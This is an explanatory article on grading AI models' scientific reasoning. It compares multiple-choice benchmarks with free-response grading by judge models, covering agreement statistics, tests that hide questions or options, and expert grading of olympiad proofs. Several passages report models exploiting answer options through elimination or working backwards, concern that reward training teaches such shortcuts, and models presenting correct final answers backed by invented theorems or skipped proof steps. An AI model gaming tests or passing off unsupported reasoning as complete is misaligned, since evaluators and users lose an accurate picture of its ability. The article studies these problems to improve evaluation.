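# Grading open-ended scientific reasoning with language-model judges, compared with multiple-choice benchmarks

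## Multiple-choice science tests and judge models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. For years, the standard benchmarks for measuring how much science an AI model knows used multiple-choice questions, many of them taken from exams or modelled on them. The model under test, the *candidate*, chooses from a list of options. The test makers have keyed one option as correct, and the others are *distractors*. The score is the share of questions on which the candidate picks the keyed option. In some newer benchmarks, the candidate instead writes a *free response*, and a second language model, the *judge*, grades it, usually using an answer or marking scheme that experts wrote beforehand.

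A line of code can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters, but deciding whether a paragraph about a reaction mechanism is right requires a chemist or a model that can stand in for one. The model makes mistakes, which someone then has to measure.

### Three well-known tests

Later multiple-choice benchmarks followed the format of MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

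In the original scoring, the testers gave the model up to five solved questions from the same subject, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". They took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as the next piece of text as its choice, so the model did not have to write anything. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% this way. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at roughly 90%, partly by educated guess.

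By early 2024 the leading models all scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, too close together for the test to separate them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the test in *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small models on the old questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They added harder problems from a website of worked solutions and from two existing collections, TheoremQA and SciBench. Then they used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to write more wrong answers until each question had ten options.

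A machine-written distractor can be correct, so a second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, flagged suspicious options and human experts decided which to delete. The review found 2,266 correct options that had been marked as wrong, most of them in questions from the original MMLU. After the deletions, 83% of the 12,032 remaining questions still had ten options, and the average was 9.47.

Models tested on MMLU-Pro write out their reasoning before they answer, so a program has to find the answer in the text. It searches for "answer is" followed by a letter, tries a second pattern if that fails, and picks an option at random if both fail.

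GPQA, the third test, depends on paid experts at almost every step. Its full set has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a public collection of ready-to-run tests. In NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, one of the benchmark's makers explains that an expert writes each question, then two other experts in the same domain and three skilled people from outside it try to answer it. The whole process cost about $120,000, with experts paid nearly $100 an hour.

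Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 GPQA questions that passed a stricter filter. For each question, either both expert checkers reached the keyed answer, or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Skilled non-experts score only 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, while the best model now scores 96.3%.

Even this much care leaves errors in the answer key. Across all the questions the team collected, the checking experts agreed with the question writer 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for mistakes the experts acknowledged. The NYU post therefore puts the share of sound questions in the Diamond set between 74% and 100%, and its author guesses that the true figure is near the upper end. Errors in the key matter just as much when a judge model grades the answers, because it usually works from the same key.

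### Why the format spread

Frederick Kelly introduced multiple-choice tests in 1916 as a quick and objective replacement for essay grading, and later warned that they rewarded looking for shortcuts, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues recount in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). Researchers adopted the format to test machines for much the same reason Kelly introduced it. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) trace the practice to MCTest, a 2013 set of 660 children's stories with four-option questions, whose makers wanted to avoid the ambiguity of free text. The MMLU team considered testing generated language but decided against it because there was no standard way to score it.

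Multiple-choice tests cost almost nothing to grade, graders don't disagree about the marks, and anyone with the questions and the answer key can repeat the test. By Raman and colleagues' count, 66% of the tasks in Meta's announcement of its Llama 3.1 models were multiple-choice. About 7% of the queries people send to chatbots are in that style. The gap matters partly because picking an answer is a different skill from producing one, and a candidate can sometimes work out the keyed option from the wording of the options alone.

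Multiple-choice grading is exact, but scores are not fully repeatable because they also depend on how the tester poses the question and reads the reply. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, gives no credit on GPQA Diamond unless the reply contains "Answer:" and a letter in the required form. Under that rule, a few older models scored between 13% and 15% because of formatting, below the 25% expected from random guessing. In another case, Anthropic reported 65% for a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, while Epoch AI got 55% averaged over 16 runs and attributes the difference to evaluation settings.

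Scores on a 198-question test also contain sampling noise. Inspect Evals lists a standard error of about three percentage points for models that score around 70%, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one such model is better than another.

A program can't grade open-ended answers by comparing option letters. If it compares strings instead, it will reject "4.00" when the key is "4", an example Truong gives in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Programmers can write rules that recognise equivalent forms of numbers and formulas, but a sentence about chemistry has too many correct paraphrases to list.

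### Three ways to use a judge

People can grade paraphrased answers, but doing so is slow and expensive. In *LLM judges on trial*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attributes the spread of judges, which it also calls autograders, to the growing volume of evaluations. It adds that evaluators have to test a judge on the task at hand before trusting it.

The information a judge model is given matters a great deal, as an MMLU-Pro question reprinted by Chandak and colleagues shows. The task is to find the total change in entropy when a 14-gram sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer key gives zero, because the gas gains about 2.9 joules per kelvin (J/K) and, in a reversible process, the surroundings lose exactly as much. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, received the question without the options and answered 2.89 J/K. It calculated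 the change for the gas but left out the surroundings.

In *reference-free judging*, the judge must decide whether a response is correct without an answer key, so it more or less has to solve the problem itself. Gemma's response is easy to misgrade this way because it uses a standard formula, gets the number of moles right, and looks like a textbook solution. A judge that makes the same mistake about the surroundings will mark it correct.

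*Answer matching* also gives the judge a *reference answer*, here "0 J/K". The judge only has to decide whether the response means the same as the reference in the context of the question, so it can reject 2.89 without using thermodynamics to work out the entropy change. A response such as "none, since the gains and losses cancel" would match, although it contains neither the digit nor the unit.

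The evaluator still has to define which answers count as the same. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents an OpenAI benchmark of olympiad problems and research tasks, includes the instructions given to its judge. The judge must accept an equivalent algebraic expression, a number that agrees after rounding to one decimal place, another name for the same compound, or the same quantity in other units. It reasons step by step and ends with a one-word verdict.

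Some tasks have no single correct answer. A full explanation of why a synthesis route works may need six separate ideas, and a response may include only four of them. For such tasks the evaluator writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached, and the judge adds up the points the response earns. The nitrogen question hardly needs one, but an illustrative rubric might give 2 points for finding half a mole of gas, 3 for the gas's gain of 2.9 J/K, 3 for the equal loss in the surroundings and 2 for the total of zero. Gemma's response would earn 5 out of 10.

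A score of 5 counts as a success only if it meets the *pass threshold*. *FrontierScience* grades each research task out of ten points and sets the threshold at seven, so a response that scored 5 would fail. Wang and colleagues also tell their judge model to follow the rubric even if the rubric appears to be wrong. This makes the grading more predictable and leaves the rubric's writers responsible for the science.

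The same response may pass when the judge has no reference answer, but it fails outright against the reference answer and earns half marks on the rubric. Any report of free-response scores should therefore describe what the judge was given.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

In all three of these uses the judge grades one response at a time, whereas much of the early work on judges had them compare two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know which chat assistants people would prefer, which is naturally tested by showing a judge two replies and asking it to choose the better one or call a tie.

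Comparing answers in pairs can pick up small differences that scoring them separately misses, and the results tend to shift less when the evaluator swaps one judge model for another. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 per question with ten candidates to 190 with twenty.

A more basic objection to comparing answers in science is that a comparison produces a winner even when both answers are wrong, while a benchmark of scientific ability has to report how often the candidate is right. Scoring one answer at a time can do that if the score measures correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, includes a sample prompt in which the judge gives a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. That may suit a chat assistant, but on the nitrogen question a wrong answer would gain points for its tidy layout.

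### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose an expert and a judge model both grade the same 200 free responses, and the expert's verdicts are correct. The counts below are hypothetical.

| | Expert: right | Expert: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| Judge rejects | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The 15 wrong answers that the judge accepts are *false positives*, and the 15 right answers that it rejects are *false negatives*. (The MMLU-Pro paper uses "false negative" differently, to mean a correct option among the distractors.) *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 125 of 140, or 89%. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 45 of 60, or 75%.

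The two kinds of error happen to cancel in this example. The expert and the judge both give the candidate 70%, even though they disagree on 30 individual answers. A matching total is therefore weak evidence that a judge grades accurately. The same judge would give a weaker candidate too high a score, because there would be more wrong answers for it to mark as correct.

The obvious summary of the table is that the two graders agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%. That figure flatters the judge. Chandak and colleagues point out that if a candidate is right 70% of the time, a "judge" that accepts everything will agree with the expert 70% of the time without reading a word. *Chance-corrected agreement* takes this into account:

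(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the table, chance agreement is the probability that two graders give the same verdict if each passes 70% of answers regardless of content. Both pass an answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Observed agreement is 0.85. The result is (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64, which is weaker agreement than the 85% figure suggests.

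This statistic is *Cohen's kappa*. *Scott's pi* uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from the average of the two graders' pass rates instead of their separate rates. When the pass rates are equal, as in the table, the two statistics are equal.

Kappa and pi differ when one grader is more lenient. Suppose the expert passes 70% of answers, the judge passes 90%, and they agree on 80%. Kappa is then 0.41 and pi is 0.38. For a fixed level of observed agreement, kappa rises as the judge's pass rate moves further from the expert's, so a judge that is too generous overall can get a higher kappa. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi for that reason. The difference is usually small in practice, but anyone comparing two published figures should check which statistic each one uses.

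Anyone building a science evaluation, or deciding whether to believe one, faces several decisions in roughly this order. The first is whether multiple-choice questions are enough, since the options may give away the answer and a final answer can reveal little about the reasoning behind it. If they aren't, the evaluator has to choose between grading with a reference answer and grading with a rubric. The choice of judge depends on the grading method, because a model that can match short answers may know too little to apply a research rubric. The evaluator then has to test the judge against human experts on the same kind of answer, and use the error rates to decide how to correct and report the final score.

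## Checking how much of a score comes from the options

In MMLU-Pro, the nitrogen question has ten options, ranging from −4.8 to 5.0 J/K, and Gemma's wrong answer, 2.89 J/K, isn't one of them. A candidate that makes the same mistake when given the options will find its answer missing and can rework the problem. The options also give away the correct answer, because nine of them end in "J/K" while the keyed one, as Chandak and colleagues point out, is just "0".

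Picking an option is therefore a different task from producing an answer. A candidate can rule out the options that can't be right and guess among the rest. It can also work backwards. For example, someone who can't solve a cubic can still find which of 1, 2, 3 and 4 solves x³ − 4x = 15 by putting each number into the equation. A candidate can also look for the odd one out, such as the only option with no unit.

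In Chandak and colleagues' formal definition, a free response is right if it belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question, whereas someone answering a multiple-choice question only has to separate one correct answer from a few wrong ones. Someone who can check any single answer can also pick from a list by checking every option. But someone who can pick from a list can't necessarily check a single answer, because picking relies on the guarantee that one of the options is right. They also found that models write longer replies when given options. The models usually try to solve the problem first, and if their answer isn't in the list, they start again or go through the options one at a time.

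An evaluator can measure how much of a score comes from the options by hiding part of the test. If the candidate sees only the options, any score reliably above chance must come from them. If it sees only the question and has to produce its own answer, the drop in its score shows how much it gained from having the options.

### Hiding the question

In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues ran a *choice-only test* on several popular benchmarks. They fine-tuned (further trained on one task) Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict, from the options alone, which one was marked correct. If a benchmark had its own training questions, they used those. Otherwise they trained the model on a random half of the test questions and scored it on the other half.

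| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Rescaled (chance = 0, perfect = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | up to 10 | about 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

The last column makes scores comparable across tests with different numbers of options. It uses a formula from Raman and colleagues, (k × accuracy − 1) ÷ (k − 1), where k is the number of options. The result can be read as the share of questions on which the model could identify the keyed option, assuming it guessed at random on the rest.

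A person can easily find some of the clues. One biology question in MMLU-Pro is about the structures that bacterial cells lack. The option marked correct lists six, including the nuclear membrane and the endoplasmic reticulum, and is much longer than any other option.

Machine-written distractors seem to make questions easier to answer from the options alone. On the rescaled measure, choice-only accuracy is almost twice as high on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro's machine-written distractors were added to make the test harder. It is also higher on SuperGPQA, a larger graduate-level test built with help from language models. When Chandak and colleagues tested an imitation of MMLU with questions and options written by a language model, choice-only accuracy was 61%, compared with 39% on the original. These comparisons aren't controlled, since the benchmarks differ in their questions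 as well as in who wrote the distractors, but the differences are all in the same direction.

Correcting a benchmark does not always remove the clues in its answer options. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Its makers chose items partly because prompted models did worse on them without the question, yet the fine-tuned model did better on GoldenSwag than on the original. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. After two researchers showed that picking the odd one out of its four options was enough for a high score, its makers cut each question to one right and one wrong option. The fine-tuned model still picked the right one 83% of the time.

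The experiment shows that the options contain clues that separate right answers from wrong ones. The figures are minimum estimates of how much the clues reveal, because a better classifier might find more. As Chandak and colleagues point out, the figures don't show that the models on a leaderboard use these clues. Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options alone and without the extra training, and a model that also has the question may not need the clues. Subtracting 41 points from a candidate's MMLU-Pro score would therefore be a mistake. The choice-only test is a way to screen a benchmark, ideally before anyone publishes scores on it.

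*Contrast sets* come closer to testing the candidate. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) recommend them in a critique of the multiple-choice format, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* A contrast set contains pairs of questions that have the same options but different correct answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A candidate that ignores the question will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The paper cites earlier work that used contrast sets of common-sense questions and found no model that ranked high because of clues in the options.

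### Hiding the options

Raman and colleagues compared scores with and without the options. They tested 27 models, from small open ones such as Qwen2.5 7B to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks in five formats. The formats differed in whether the model got options, whether "none of the above" sometimes replaced the correct option, and whether the model could reason before seeing the options, after seeing them, or both. The detailed figures here come from their 2025 text. The 2026 version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has the same models, benchmarks and main conclusions.

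Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", make no sense without the answer options. The researchers filtered these out of MMLU based on their wording, so the comparison covers questions that a candidate could reasonably answer without seeing the options.

Subtracting one score from the other would overstate the effect, because a candidate with options can guess when it doesn't know. The measure of exploitation therefore allows for luck:

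E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy in free text, and k is the number of options. Suppose a candidate scores 90% with four options and 60% without them. If it solved 60% of the questions and guessed on the other 40%, it would get a quarter of the guesses right and score 70%. It scored 90%, so the options added 20 points beyond what guessing can explain. The formula gives the same result: (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20. With ten options, the same two scores would give 0.26, because guessing would have helped less.

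The maximum possible E falls as a model's score without options rises. A candidate can't score above 100% with options, so E can't exceed (1 − A_FT) × (k − 1)/k. On the study's questions, o3 scored 77.34% without options, which would cap its E at 0.17 if each question had four options, however heavily it relied on them. A very strong model may therefore have a low E only because options could add little to its score.

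Raman and colleagues report that all models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they got the options before reasoning. They describe an even larger difference for *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. That can't be true of o3, whose gap can be 23 points at most. But nearly every model still did better with options after adjusting for guessing, and reasoning models generally had the highest values of E. Among reasoning models, larger size did not reliably mean a higher E. The three highest values belonged to models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, partly because almost all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so the larger ones could outscore the smaller ones by much only in free text.

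Reasoning models were sometimes right with options and wrong without them. Only about 23% of these cases had the harmless explanation that the model made a small slip, such as arriving at 3.1 when the answer is 3.2, and picked the nearest option.

Some of the gain came from the options alone. When the researchers hid the question but let the models reason, even the weakest reasoning model did better than the best of the others, and Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance. The rest of the gain requires the question and the options together, as working backwards does. To isolate it, the researchers also made candidates reason about the question first and only then pick from the list. They gave credit for a question if the candidate got it right either this way or in free text, and then calculated:

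(accuracy with everything − accuracy from options alone) − (accuracy when reasoning first − 1/k)

Suppose a candidate scores 90% when it sees the question and four options together, 35% when it sees only the options, and 70% when it reasons about the question before seeing the options. Seeing the question adds 55 points to the options-only score, while reasoning first adds 45 points to the 25% expected by chance. The 10-point difference comes from reasoning with the question and options together. The researchers found a positive difference for all but one of the models they measured this way.

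Reasoning models may do this so well because of their training. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues study reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers a program can check. They warn that a model trained this way on multiple-choice questions may learn to get its reward by guessing or simple elimination. Raman and colleagues compared finished models, so their results fit this explanation but don't test it.

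Options also make wrong answers harder to interpret. Raman and colleagues add in the 2026 version of their study that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made. If a candidate chose 3.2 J/K on the nitrogen question, a chemist can't assume that it calculated 3.2, because it may have calculated 2.89 and picked the closest option.

### "None of the above" and harder distractors

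Two obvious remedies keep the multiple-choice format. A test maker can replace the correct answer with "none of the above" in some questions, so that a candidate can't rely on the right answer being listed, or can write more convincing wrong answers.

Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" weakens the clues in the options. When Raman and colleagues did this for a quarter of the items and hid the question, scores on most benchmarks moved closer to chance, and the lead of reasoning models over the others shrank from 12.6% to 5.3%. But the models also guessed the new option too often. It was correct 25% of the time, but reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and the other models 30%. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question, to which "none of the above" is a common answer.

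With the question visible, removing the correct option lowered most models' scores by 2 to 15 percentage points, even when they had reasoned about the question first. For example, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, wrongly chose "none of the above" only 6% of the time when the correct answer was listed, so it had no strong bias toward that option. When the correct answer was missing, it chose "none of the above" 58% of the time and a wrong answer the rest of the time. A person who had solved the problem would rarely choose a wrong answer there. In the ordinary format, the model would have received credit for some of the questions it missed.

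Harder distractors only partly kept models from exploiting the answer options. When the researchers hid the question, MMLU-Pro was harder for most models to exploit than MMLU, but models without special reasoning training still typically scored 5% to 10% on the rescaled measure, where chance is zero. Two Mistral models exploited MMLU-Pro more than MMLU, and reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro's options more than the other models exploited MMLU's.

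This seems to contradict the choice-only experiment, in which MMLU-Pro's options gave away more about the answers than the other test's did. The difference is probably in the training. Chandak and colleagues' model was trained on thousands of sets of options and could learn patterns left by the person or model that wrote the distractors. A model that is only prompted answers each set without that training. More convincing distractors can therefore mislead a prompted model while still containing a regular pattern that a model trained on similar material can use. An evaluator often doesn't know what a candidate model has trained on.

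### Grading errors on both sides

E is reliable only if the two accuracies used to calculate it are reliable. Raman and colleagues graded free-text answers with a rule-based program instead of a judge. The program looks for a final answer in a marked box, tries to read it as a number, and accepts it if it equals the key after rounding. If that fails, the program tries to read the answer and the key as formulas and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. The comparison code has no step for recognising paraphrases, so a candidate that wrote "the changes cancel" for the nitrogen question would get no credit.

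Every right answer that the program rejects lowers A_FT and so raises E. In the example above, suppose the candidate really got 65% of the free-text questions right, but the program rejected some of those answers and scored it at 60%. With correct grading, E would be 0.16 instead of 0.20. For strict grading to explain all of the 0.20, the true free-text accuracy would have to be about 87%, which would mean that the program had rejected almost a third of the right answers. That seems unlikely for numerical answers, but more plausible for answers in words.

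Two other results suggest that the gap is mostly real. When models reasoned first and then picked an option, they could no longer lose the mark for paraphrasing the answer, but in most cases they still did worse than when they had the options from the start. That comparison is also imperfect, because some models reached the right answer and then picked the wrong letter. The rate of this error ranged from under 1% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Counting the better of the two results corrects for the error only if the program had accepted the free-text answer.

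The other result comes from Chandak and colleagues, who graded free responses by answer matching. They kept only the GPQA Diamond questions that people thought had a single answer and were clear without options. Scores on these questions fell by more than 20 percentage points across models, and the best model they tested reached 60%. Strict string rules can't explain that drop, because answer matching accepts paraphrases. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would do better.

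Errors in reading multiple-choice replies have the opposite effect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU that experts had rechecked, and on two science tests for schoolchildren. They compared ways of finding the chosen letter in a reply and had people read 1,000 replies as a check. With a strict answer format, a program that searches for phrases such as "the answer is" agreed almost perfectly with the human readers (a kappa of 0.98). When models reasoned freely before answering, kappa fell to 0.84.

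The loss was greatest in science and mathematics, where free reasoning helped most. On those questions, the search found no answer in 11.3% of the replies with step-by-step reasoning. Replacing the search with a small language model trained to extract answers raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 47.2%. When the search misses answers, A_MC is too low, and so is E.

Extraction models also make mistakes, and some of these raise the candidate's score. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another. The better of their two extractors marked only 1.9% of these as having no valid answer. When replies were deliberately ambiguous, the extractors often answered the question themselves. On the school science tests, the larger extractor was right up to 90% of the time when it did this, which would have given the candidate credit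 for answers it never gave.

Molfese and colleagues expected larger models to behave similarly but didn't test any. Models that follow instructions reliably should lose fewer marks to formatting. Even so, an evaluator who computes E should read a sample of the failed replies in both formats, because the two kinds of error may not cancel out.

### When a candidate works out the question

When a model answers correctly without seeing the question, it is sometimes making legitimate inferences from the options rather than cheating. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options for 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions, and told them to use "any strategy necessary". All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

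The researchers ran every model with and without step-by-step reasoning. On the full questions, reasoning raised accuracy in most of the 36 model-benchmark pairs (the paper gives the count as both 25 and 27). With the question hidden, it helped in only 15, and letting one of the models reason for longer added little. If long reasoning mainly helped models find clues in the options, we would expect a larger gain with the question hidden.

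The researchers then read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC and sorted the strategies into types. Some strategies relied on shallow clues, which were associated with wrong answers. One model, for example, chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out statements that were false in themselves, noticed that three options belonged to one category, or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed at the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, the figures were 9% and 13%.

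A model that can reconstruct a chemistry question from its four answer options and then solve it probably knows some chemistry, so a high choice-only score doesn't prove that either the benchmark or the model is defective. The percentages are also weaker evidence of what the models were doing than they seem, because a written trace may not match the process that produced the answer. The traces did pass several checks. For instance, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from a trace more than 90% of the time. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also can't rule out that some models had seen the questions in training, although no reconstructed question matched the original word for word.

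The distinction matters less to an evaluator who wants to predict how a model will do without options, because a real user doesn't supply four possible answers from which to reconstruct the problem. Inferring the problem from the options and noticing a missing unit both raise A_MC above what the candidate could score alone, so E should include both. The distinction does matter for repairing a test, because the traces show which items have a fault that someone can fix.

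One ARC question is about whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Given only these options, without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle.

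### Keeping the format and repairing it

Because of fixes like the gas stove example, some researchers would rather improve multiple-choice tests than abandon them. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber agree that the format is poor at testing whether a model can generate an answer, but they still want to use it to test objective facts and reading comprehension. They argue that the alternatives are hard to extend to every subject, harder to reproduce and easy to game. Most of the fixes they propose come from a century of school examinations.

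Their simplest rule is that the same person or model should write all the options for a question, from the same source and in the same way. HellaSwag broke this rule by pairing human-written endings with model-written distractors, and it has the highest choice-only accuracy they know of. MMLU-Pro has a milder form of the same problem because it mixes exam options with machine-written distractors.

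Examiners can also take marks off for wrong answers and let candidates abstain. With four options, a penalty of a third of a point makes a blind guess worth nothing on average: 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. But a candidate that has ruled out two options still gains a third of a point on average by guessing between the other two, so the penalty mostly removes the effect of luck, and candidates can still benefit from information in the options.

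Another fix is to pose the question alone, let the candidate work out an answer, then show the options and require an immediate choice. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for free-text performance as long as candidates did all their reasoning before they saw the options. This method keeps the exact grading of a multiple-choice test and removes most opportunities to work backwards from the options. The questions must make sense without the options, and the evaluator must be able to switch off the model's reasoning for the second step, which was possible with the Qwen3 models but isn't with every reasoning model. Candidates that are bad at matching their own answer to a letter will also lose marks unfairly, so the reasoning and selection results are worth reporting separately.

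Chandak and colleagues expect that writing specific questions with a single short answer will be easier and more useful than continuing to improve distractors. They are probably right for most scientific uses, because a researcher who asks a model for a mechanism or a value seldom has a list guaranteed to contain it. But a test with options measures the right skill when the work does start from a list, such as when a laboratory wants to pick the best of ten candidate catalysts.

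## Deciding when a final answer is too little evidence of reasoning

Removing the options stops a candidate from picking an answer from a list, but the grade may still depend only on the final number. The correct answer to the nitrogen question is zero. A candidate could reach zero by incorrectly arguing that a gas's entropy can't change while its temperature stays constant, and answer matching would give this response the same mark as a correct derivation.

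A final answer of zero also omits the assumption that makes it correct. The gas's entropy gain and the surroundings' loss cancel only if the expansion is reversible. If the gas expanded freely into a vacuum, the total entropy change would be 2.9 J/K. A candidate that never considered reversibility gets the reversible case right and the free expansion wrong, and a grader can't detect this gap from the answer of zero alone.

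Wrong answers are seldom more informative than right ones. Gemma's mistake happens to be identifiable from its answer of 2.89, but usually a grader can't tell whether a wrong number at the end of five steps came from a misunderstanding in step two or a dropped minus sign in step five.

### A score of 70% from derivations that succeed 40% of the time

Suppose a question with four options requires a derivation of five steps. The candidate completes all five 40% of the time. When it fails, it can still rule out two options, and it guesses between the other two. Its expected score is

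0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70

Of every 70 right answers, 40 come from a complete derivation and 30 from a guess. With four options, the correction for guessing used for the choice-only test turns 70% into (4 × 0.70 − 1) ÷ 3, or 60%, instead of the true 40%, because it assumes that the candidate guesses among all four. To get 40%, an evaluator would have to know that the candidate had narrowed the list to two, and they can't tell that from the chosen letter.

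The error grows if someone uses the score to predict longer work. A reader who takes 70% as the completion rate would expect the candidate to finish two such derivations in a row 49% of the time (0.70 × 0.70). The real rate is 16% (0.40 × 0.40).

The score also understates progress. If the five steps are independent and equally hard, a completion rate of 40% means the candidate gets each step right about 83% of the time. Raising that to 90% would raise the completion rate to 59%, a gain of 19 points. The score would rise by only about 10 points, to 80%, because the candidate was already guessing the right answer to half of the derivations it can now complete.

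Free-response questions make guessing harder but still possible. Many competition problems have a small whole number or a simple formula as their answer, and a candidate can often guess it after trying a few cases.

### Right answers with failed proofs

Mathematics competitions offer the best evidence on how often this happens, because experts can grade a written proof as well as its last line. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, took 455 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Seven evaluators, all former national olympiad medallists or people with or working towards a relevant doctorate, read the solutions of five models. No model produced fully correct solutions to more than 3.8% of the problems. On the problems that have a definite final answer, the models looked far better:

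| Model | Final answer right | Share of those with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The last column is probably based on few solutions, since 12.5% is one in eight and 14.3% is one in seven. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the pattern is the same for all five models.

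In one of the paper's examples, a model gives the right answer without proving it. The task is to find all functions *f* for which f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model tries simple forms, finds that f(x) = kx works, and presents that as the solution. It doesn't attempt to show that no other function works, which is most of the problem. Other solutions relied on theorems that don't exist, assumed what they had to prove, or generalised from a few cases. Invented facts were the most common fault in four of the five models. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only the final answer.

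*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of their release to avoid problems the models might have seen in training. It eventually covered 11 models, with four attempts at each problem. Two experts independently graded each solution out of seven points. The best model, a version of DeepSeek R1 released two months after the contest, averaged 12.6 of 42 points (30%). Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, although leading models were matching top human competitors in contests that check only a numerical answer.

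The graders also recorded the first step at which each solution failed, which a final answer can't reveal. Flawed logic was the most common failure, while arithmetic was mostly sound. The model o3-mini often skipped a crucial step by calling it trivial. Another model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions of problem 5 but gave "2" as its final answer, so a grader who saw only that answer would have missed its progress.

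USAMO problems are harder than those in the numerical contests, so some of this gap reflects difficulty. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on IMO-Bench, a set of tests from Google DeepMind. GPT-5 got 65.6% of the short-answer problems right but earned 20.0% of the points on the advanced proofs. It earned 59.0% on the basic proofs, so harder problems may account for much of the drop from 65.6% to 20.0%.

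The change in the models' ranking matters more. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5 on short answers, with 67.9%, but well below GPT-5 on both sets of proofs, with 37.6% and 11.4%. Someone who used the short-answer scores to choose between the two for writing derivations would have picked the worse model.

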